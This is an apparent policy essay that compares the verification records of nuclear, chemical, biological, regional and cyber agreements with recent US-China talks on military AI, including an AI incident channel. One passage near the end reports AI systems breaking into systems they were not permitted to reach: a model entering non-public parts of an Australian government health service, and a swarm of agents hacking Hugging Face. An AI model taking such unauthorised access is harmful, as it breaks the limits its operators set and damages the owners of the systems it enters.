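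The experiment came eight months after the INF Treaty, when both sides had already agreed in principle to admit foreigners. It is therefore better evidence that joint work can build confidence in instruments than that it can persuade a hostile government to open its test site. Neither side could learn what the other intended to do next from a good measurement of one declared explosion.

### New START and the end of inspections

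The New START treaty came into force in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It also let inspectors count warheads, which satellites could not do. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

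On those ten visits, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The covers were a simple way to ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspectors learned the number of warheads and little else.

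American and Russian inspectors had carried out 328 inspections under New START by early 2020, and the two governments had exchanged 19,852 notifications about their forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The number of inspections was close to the maximum, since the treaty allows the two countries a combined 36 a year. Inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

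New START inspections stopped in 2020 by mutual agreement because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the dispute began when the United States tried to restart them. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) reports that Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June, but it continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989.

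The United States and Russia both said they would still respect New START's limits. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it. American intelligence on its own could rule out a large build-up but not confirm the exact count.

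The State Department acknowledges that inspections might not have settled that question either. If Russia had put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it had overloaded one in a hundred. The inspections were most useful against cheating large enough to matter militarily. They also supported the declarations, since a government that lied ran some risk of exposure every time inspectors picked a missile.

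Both countries apparently stayed within or close to the limits for several years after inspections stopped. Trust cannot explain this, because they had very little by then. A better explanation is that neither had much to gain from exceeding the limits. Both had planned their new weapons around them, and each could have responded to a breach by the other by loading spare warheads onto existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that if both loaded as many as possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

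In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov promised six days later that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Trump wanted a new treaty, and American officials wanted any future talks to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations at that stage.

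### Where talks stand after Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders' statement set out no steps towards limiting nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

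There were faint signs that positions were shifting. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. He may have omitted it to signal flexibility, or simply because the speech was short. On the same morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing for me to do".

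The Chinese and American governments held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has similarly said that Moscow will not discuss arms control separately from the rest of its relations with Washington.

For much of the Cold War and the years just after it, negotiators kept nuclear talks fairly separate from other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists doubts they still can, and thinks the three countries are unlikely to send inspectors to each other soon. It points to a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which states would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and track bombers. Such an agreement would need much less trust than New START did but, as under SALT I, satellites would not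 show how many warheads each missile carried.

### The order of trust and inspection

The order seems to have depended on how intrusive the checks were. In 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons while deeply distrusting each other, because each could monitor the other from outside. Inspectors entered Soviet bases only after Gorbachev had become less afraid of the United States and Moscow had gained a strong reason to want a deal. Some trust probably did come first in that case, mainly on the Soviet side, which had been refusing access.

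It is much less clear that inspections then increased trust in the other side's aims. They may even make a rival's good behaviour less informative about those aims. In the earlier example of a notification rule, ten years of compliance raised trust from 0.2 to about 0.58. Suppose instead that strong inspections deter cheating, so that a peaceful state complies in 99 years out of 100 and a greedy one in 95. Ten years of compliance would then raise trust only from 0.2 to about 0.27. The inspecting government would have good reason to believe its rival was complying, but not that it would continue after the inspectors left.

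New START fits this pattern, since members of the House Armed Services Committee still argued in 2023, after hundreds of inspections, that Russia could not be trusted and that extending the treaty had been naive. Defenders of inspection can reply that inspections gave both countries habits, staff and precedents that later treaties used. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. For example, the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, which mattered more to them. This benefit is real, but it may have come more from learning that inspections were bearable than from learning that the other side was trustworthy.

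Intrusive verification seems able to survive a bad relationship between states, but not open hostility. Inspections between the United States and Russia continued after Russia annexed Crimea, and the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The pause may have made Russia's later refusal easier, because Moscow only had to decline to restart them. Even so, no inspections resumed once the two countries were on opposite sides of a major war.

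### What carries over to AI

Baker's comparison with AI is mostly about training large models on thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on such training would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed.

Some of those problems are very similar. Nuclear material, like AI chips, has civilian uses, so inspectors have to watch civilian industry as well as the armed forces. Inspectors also face governments with the money and skill to deceive them.

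Secret facilities were the worst weakness of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on sites that governments declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres could likewise miss undeclared ones.

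The strongest nuclear verification systems did better, as Baker finds no known major failure among them and only a few known attempts at serious violations, all of them detected. The record cannot include violations that nobody discovered, but it is still encouraging for agreements about large, physical installations.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging for military software. Inspectors could count 1,846 missiles, or the covered warheads on one missile, but they could not count the copies of a targeting program. The inspectors at Votkinsk could also watch a large part of Soviet missile production from a single gate. Software has no such site to watch, because any of a country's many companies, laboratories and military units could write it. The precedent therefore gives far more support to a limit on large training runs, which need countable chips from a few producers, than to a promise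 of human control.

Limits on military AI also lack the safety margin that kept New START working after inspections stopped. Loading extra warheads onto submarines takes months, and refilling empty silos would take years, so each side could tolerate some uncertainty about the other's numbers. A government that found its rival had removed human approval from a launch system might have only minutes to respond.

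Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand quickly later if they choose, and developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. The history supports the first suggestion, although expansion can be slow. The 1963 treaty was also meant as a first step, towards a ban on all tests, but the next agreement in that line, a 150-kiloton limit, did not come into force until 1990.

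## What chemical, biological, regional and cyber agreements show

The nuclear treaties make it hard to tell the sources of trust apart, because interests, leaders and inspections all changed in the late 1980s. Other agreements allow better comparisons. States have banned biological and chemical weapons in similar terms but check compliance very differently. Argentina and Brazil ended a nuclear rivalry while both were replacing military rule with civilian government. The two largest members of the Open Skies Treaty left it after years of regular flights. China's 2015 promise to stop one kind of hacking is the nearest precedent for a promise about software.

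### Two bans with almost the same members

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical ones. The biological convention has 189 members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), and the chemical convention has 193. Governments condemn both kinds of weapon in much the same language. If trust came mainly from shared values, they would probably have accepted similar checks under both treaties.

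| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A support unit of about four people | An agency in The Hague with its own inspectors |
| Routine checks | None, only voluntary exchanges of information | Inspections of declared stockpiles and chemical plants |
| If a member suspects cheating | It can ask the UN Security Council to investigate | It can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice |

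Interests explain some of the difference. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to its nuclear arsenal, so it had no strong reason to insist on inspectors. Both superpowers still had huge stocks of chemical weapons in the 1980s, and each wanted to see the other's destroyed. Timing also explains some of the difference, since Moscow was still refusing foreign inspectors in 1972 and had accepted them by 1993. It doesn't explain all of it, because relations were friendlier in the 1990s and negotiators still failed, after six years of trying, to add inspectors to the biological treaty.

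The weapons themselves probably mattered more. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which it must store somewhere, whereas a laboratory can grow a biological agent from a small sample. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe add that armed forces kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of the military. Most of the resistance came from chemical companies, which pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is so widespread that inspectors would see many unrelated secrets.

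The biological convention is the only agreement they find on any dead-zone technology. They count it as support for their theory because its lack of verification made it flawed. This is generous to the theory, since states did reach an agreement, but the treaty's history mostly supports their reading.

### The hidden Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the biological convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, which carried out much of the work, estimated that about 70,000 people took part. About 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a covert military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Russian and American researchers traced the outbreak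 to the laboratory only after the Cold War, according to *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* in The Moscow Times.

Fear seems to have been one motive. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme, think Soviet officials made more anthrax because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Soviet officials apparently never believed that the United States had closed its own programme, and an American disinformation campaign may have strengthened their suspicion (*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS). The United States had in fact closed it but had no way to prove this. Mutual inspections might therefore have helped the United States as well as exposing the Soviet programme, but the Soviet government had 70,000 people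 working on a banned weapon and would have been unlikely to welcome inspectors.

False accusations about biological weapons made true ones easier to dismiss. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), his testimony to the US House of Representatives, Leitenberg said that from 1949 onwards Moscow had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. When American officials later raised the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, no neutral inspectorate could establish which government was lying.

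The programme also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, as several proposals for verifying AI agreements do. Tens of thousands of people knew something about it, but Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A National Defense University paper says that Biopreparat's scientists learned parts of the plan from military colleagues who talked while they worked together or relaxed.

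Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The Soviet Union took part while hiding its weapons programme. Fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in any year before 2021, according to *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024), a Johns Hopkins University study. The study also casts doubt on how complete and accurate the declarations are. A record 113 states, about 60 per cent of the membership, filed one in 2024. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports a broad consensus that the declarations contain too little detail to assess compliance. The exchanges have probably helped governments keep track of their own laboratories. But a state that wants to cheat can fill in the form as easily as an honest one, which is a problem for the institutional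 view that almost forty years of exchanges should have made members more confident in each other.

### The failure of the 2001 protocol

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention a verification system, with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected cheating. They wanted any government considering cheating to doubt that it could keep the work secret, though they did not expect to catch every violation.

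In July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states negotiating the biological weapons protocol supported the chairman's draft, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims). The United States then rejected it. The American negotiator, Mahley, argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

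Mahley was describing a severe trade-off between transparency and security. This may have been partly an excuse, but the United States did have secrets to protect in its large pharmaceutical industry and its undisclosed research on defences against biological attack.

Washington's democratic allies in Europe supported the draft, so shared values did not decide the matter. It is less clear that the United States alone caused the protocol to fail. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some other participants had wanted to weaken the convention all along.

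Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Progress depends on consensus, so a single government can block it. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the annual meeting in December 2025 could not adopt a programme of work or even its rules of procedure. According to CBW Events, about a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute.

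By late August 2026 the BWC working group had provisionally agreed on about 93 per cent of its report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists the unresolved issues, including whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding. Members also disagreed strongly about export controls, which some see as a safeguard and others as an unfair barrier to peaceful research (NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)). The group's last session opens on 7 December 2026, and even if it succeeds, the main result will be an agreement to keep discussing verification.

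CBW Events gives the treaty a major part of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. Most states may simply not want these weapons, which would fit the interest-based view, but the stigma the treaty attaches to them may be one reason why.

### Chemical stockpiles and Syria

Members of the chemical convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine-tenths of it American or Russian, and inspectors confirmed that all of it was destroyed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Self-interest helped a great deal, because the weapons were ageing, dangerous to store and of little use against well-protected troops. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, years before the treaty. Inspections let each country see that the other was destroying its weapons, even as relations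 went from friendly to hostile over two decades.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have accused others of cheating. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the suspect might clean up the site and then claim to have been cleared. Inspectors are much better at counting stockpiles than at finding the small quantities an assassin needs. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent used in a 2018 attack in England and a poison that it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)). If Britain is right, Russia kept a chemical weapons capability through nearly two decades of inspections.

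Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, and foreign ships had carried the last of them away by June 2014. The removal did not depend on anyone trusting President Bashar al-Assad. His government used sarin again in 2017, and investigators from the treaty's agency also blamed it for chlorine attacks. After Assad fell in December 2024, the agency estimated that his programme might have involved more than 100 sites, far more than he had declared.

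Interests best explain Syria's record. Assad gave up most of the stockpile when he feared American bombs and resumed chemical attacks when he feared them less. Syria also joined the chemical convention, which has inspectors, but signed and never ratified the biological convention, which has none. The threat of air strikes explains that choice, which neither Syria's values nor its attitude to inspectors would have predicted. But interests alone could not have provided verification. The institution's inspectors verified the removal of 1,300 tonnes of material during a civil war, and its investigators later documented the violations in enough detail for members to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021.

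### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both under military rule, had ambitious nuclear programmes and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1991, after a series of small steps, they were inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

| Date | Step | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | They settle a dispute over dams on the Paraná river | Both military |
| May 1980 | Brazil's president visits Buenos Aires and they agree to cooperate on nuclear energy | Both military |
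| November 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil about a secret uranium enrichment plant before announcing it publicly | Both military |
| November 1985 | Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney meet at Foz do Iguaçu and issue a joint nuclear declaration | Both civilian |
| 1987–88 | Each president visits the other country's enrichment plant | Both civilian |
| November 1990 | Their successors agree on a common system for accounting for nuclear material | Both civilian |
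| July 1991 | They create a joint inspection agency, ABACC | Both civilian |

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. In December 1991 the two countries also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Argentina and Brazil began their reconciliation when both were dictatorships, and Argentina's military government gave Brazil the first important secret. Nobody visited an enrichment plant until both countries had civilian presidents, which fits the value-based view. But democracy may have worked less through a shared identity than by changing what the presidents wanted. Brazil's armed forces had run a secret nuclear programme alongside the official one, so a president who brought in Argentine inspectors also gained some control over his own officers.

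The two countries also had good reasons to stop competing. The dam dispute had been their most serious quarrel, and neither claimed the other's territory. In the 1980s both were deep in debt and wanted more trade. Both also resented foreign restrictions on nuclear technology, and mutual inspection let them reassure suppliers without first joining a treaty they considered unfair. But most of these interests existed by the early 1980s, so they do not by themselves explain why inspections took until 1991.

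The institutional account fits the intervening years best. Each visit or advance notice gave the other side evidence for judging the next, more intrusive step. The process also survived a serious challenge in August 1986, when a Brazilian newspaper revealed that a military base had a deep shaft that looked like a nuclear test site. Sarney's government denied that it was one. Alfonsín continued the process, the visits to the enrichment plants followed, and President Fernando Collor ceremonially closed the shaft in 1990.

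India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, through wars and crises, but have never inspected each other. A regular exchange evidently does not lead to inspections while two states have a live territorial dispute and each wants a bomb. Interests therefore seem to have made the South American agreement possible, while contact between the two governments was the main reason it led to inspections. In South America, trust clearly came first, since by 1991 each government already had good reason to think the other wasn't building a bomb.

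Nuclear technology also made inspections easier to accept. *Dual Use Deception* explains that nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military activities, so inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces. Few military AI systems are as isolated. In 1967, West Germany worried that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would expose its army, and it saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that it was not building a bomb. Even so, in 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges from international inspectors behind panels until the two sides agreed on a way to check the plant without a full view of the machines.

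### The Open Skies Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Soviet leaders rejected it as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. It came into force in 2002, and by 2020 its 34 members had made more than 1,500 flights. Officers from the observed country flew with the visiting crew, and any member could buy copies of the pictures.

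The Open Skies Treaty is close to an ideal case for the institutional view, with fixed rules, regular contact between officers and a commission in Vienna for complaints. It should have produced trust, or at least a strong habit of cooperation, but Russia limited flights over its territory of Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and in 2019 refused one over a major military exercise. The commission did not settle these disputes. The United States left in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021 after failing to get guarantees that America's allies would not pass their pictures to Washington. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists Open Skies with other abandoned treaties that had stabilised competition between East and West.

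Interests explain the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty better than shared values do. Shared values would have predicted a split between Russia and the democracies, but the United States left first, against the wishes of several European allies. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, American satellites already took sharper pictures, and the air force needed new aircraft to continue the flights. European members without such satellites had more to lose and stayed. The treaty then became a bad bargain for Russia, which could no longer fly over the United States, while American allies could still photograph Russia and might share the pictures with Washington.

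The institution did not make the treaty valuable enough to keep its largest members. It allowed the smaller members to continue without them, but most of those countries are allies with little need to photograph each other's territory.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The pledge did not ban ordinary espionage, so it would not have forbidden the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which the United States had discovered earlier that year and American officials linked to China. The two sides also set up ministerial talks on cybercrime, but no inspections.

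The pledge limited what the governments could do with their hackers, not which tools they could have. *Dual Use Deception* recommends this approach for technologies in the dead zone, because states can observe the effects of an action more easily than they can observe software. But states can then respond only after the damage is done.

Security firms then became unofficial monitors. In October 2015 CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the pledge. In June 2016 FireEye reported that intrusions by 72 groups it associated with China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. Both reports could be right, because a large fall would still leave some attacks.

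FireEye's figures do not show that the pledge caused the fall. The decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. Hacking also moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to detect. The firms would have recorded the same 90 per cent drop if intrusions had only halved but the chance of detecting each one had fallen from 50 to 10 per cent.

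They also had to guess the thieves' purpose. The pledge forbade stealing a jet engine design to help a commercial aircraft manufacturer but allowed stealing it to help an air force, and the same design could help either. A promise that AI will only assist an officer's decision has a similar weakness, because the same recorded action can result from permitted or forbidden use.

By 2018 American officials had stopped defending the pledge. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the pledge's limits. In December, the Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to Chinese intelligence, with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their clients. China denied the accusations. Some researchers think the theft continued but became less visible, while others think China held back for a year or two and then resumed it.

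On the second reading, interests predicted the course of events well. In the weeks before Xi's visit, Washington had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets, so China had reason to make a promise. Once the trade war began in 2018, China faced tariffs anyway and had less to gain from restraint. The value-based view would have predicted trouble from the start, because the United States regards commercial spying as quite different from spying for national security, and China had never distinguished the two so sharply. It did not predict that China would sign, or that it would soon make the same promise to Britain and the G20. The institutional view predicted events least well, since the ministers met only a few times and the talks lapsed without resolving the accusations.

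### Agreements that nobody tried to make

Governments considered all of these agreements worth signing. They usually do not start talks they expect to fail, so the historical record gives a distorted picture of what makes agreements work.

Interests explain the outcome in most of the cases above, but this may be partly because studies of signed agreements leave out rivals that never trusted each other enough to negotiate. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals would each gain from an agreement, but only 20 pairs trust each other enough to begin talks. All 20 sign, and four of the agreements later collapse because one side's interests change. A historian who studies only those 20 treaties will attribute every failure to interests and none to a lack of trust, even though a lack of trust prevented the other 80 agreements.

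Missing agreements are also hard to interpret. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states make no deal if inspections would reveal too much, but they also need no deal if neither wants the weapon. These situations look the same from outside, though evidence of what officials believed at the time can help to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman looked for such evidence in three settings, which they chose because the periods, weapons and states differed widely, and they included successful agreements as well as failures. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but they involve great powers and their opponents, whose archives are unusually full.

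Undetected cheating also distorts the record. A scholar who reviewed the biological convention in 1985 could have found suspicions about Sverdlovsk but no proof, and might have concluded that the treaty had succeeded without verification. Any treaty violated by a similar programme that is still secret would still be wrongly counted as a success.

*Dual Use Deception* goes further than most studies to avoid these problems. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, including several that states never managed to limit. For example, they traced three rounds of failed American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. They left out communications equipment, manufacturing methods, and components such as microprocessors. No treaty limits these, so including them would have made the theory look stronger, even though states may never have had much reason to limit them.

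Excluding components was a sensible precaution, but it matters for AI. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI will fall into the dead zone and that attempts to control it will face insurmountable obstacles. They base this on how states dealt with weapons such as drones and anti-satellite systems. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would count chips, which are the kind of component their study excluded. The study is therefore much better evidence about the chances of inspecting a weapon's software than about the chances of limiting the hardware that trains it.

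## What states have agreed on military AI since 2023, and on what basis

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit the chips that train AI models or the software inside weapons. Larger groups of states have signed declarations of principle. None of these steps gives a state the right to check another's military AI.

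### Geneva and the nuclear statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no major agreement in what the two sides published afterwards. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

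On the institutional view, states build trust by repeating such talks. After these talks, the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue on the subject, a gap that Xiao (2026) describes as remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the point, which makes it the firmest commitment the two countries have made on military AI. Self-interest best explains the agreement, since each government had reason to want the rule for its own protection, so the statement revealed little about either side's wider aims. It covered only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning data and the list of options that an officer sees beforehand.

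Biden left office two months later, but the idea persisted. Lonergan thinks the wording China used after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 echoes the 2024 statement.

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Trump and Xi revived the official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments seem to have wanted different things from it. Bessent hoped to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, while China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

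Two rivals could both gain from keeping AI models from criminals and terrorists, and neither would have to limit its own armed forces. A Chinese commentator quoted in China Daily argues generally for this kind of cooperation, on cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors and the protection of infrastructure, and calls it "responsible self-protection".

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks, the eighth round under an existing arrangement. This meant that officials who already met often would discuss AI. But Bessent and He are responsible for economic policy, not for weapons or command systems, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too. The two governments also agreed to speed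 up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Later that week, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
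|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the version the Chinese government published a day later didn't include it. The different names may still be only a matter of taste, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems much more capable than today's, so in a dispute, a government that didn't want to report an accident with an ordinary targeting program could argue that the agreement never covered such programs.

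Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States would use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. In the same remarks, he said that respect between the two countries includes respecting each other's choice of social system (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). This is close to the opposite of value-based trust, because Wang was asking Washington to cooperate with a government whose values it does not share.

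It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither appears to have announced a separate session since. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments may count that conversation as the exchange, but it lasted only a few minutes and was not the technical meeting China had asked for.

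The two sides had also described the agenda differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. China's public summary listed neither subject.

### What the incident channel still lacks

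The governments have not said who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what the receiving side should do after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private, but the officers on duty need to know it before the first alert arrives. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack.

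Recent accidents suggest that the threshold will be hard to set. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would presumably want to know at once. But Washington could not send the alert until the company had noticed the intrusion, understood it and told the government. Lim and Kok point out that the plan includes no role for private companies.

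Experts disagree about whether the channel needs trust to work. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the two sides don't need to establish strategic trust first, because the channel rests on vulnerabilities they share. Sun is probably right about simple warnings, since each side wants to know when a strange intrusion was an accident and neither gives up much by saying so. Chen's view fits better if the talks move on to weapons or the copying of models, which he hopes future meetings will address.

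### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would be the most important of these steps, if it is what Bessent says it is. He described it to the American broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of it:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
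- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision an AI system makes, while the other two cover only major ones. A warship's defences may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Letting AI run them without human approval would seem to break the first version but probably not the others. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since it could cover an officer who is merely on the loop.

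The official Chinese account reports no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His proposal was about AI in general and did not mention military decisions. The account does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it distinguishes agreements from Xi's own remarks.

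The leaders may have accepted a military rule in conversation, and Beijing may have preferred to publish the broader phrase. Or Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment while listing the trip's achievements on television. Caution is warranted because an American account of what both leaders had accepted also differed from the Chinese one in September, over "super intelligence". The two accounts show at most that Xi wants AI to stay under human control and that Bessent believes this extends to major military operations.

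A promise is worth more when it is public, because a government loses some standing if other countries catch it breaking a rule it has publicly accepted. China has not published this promise, so it could deny having made it.

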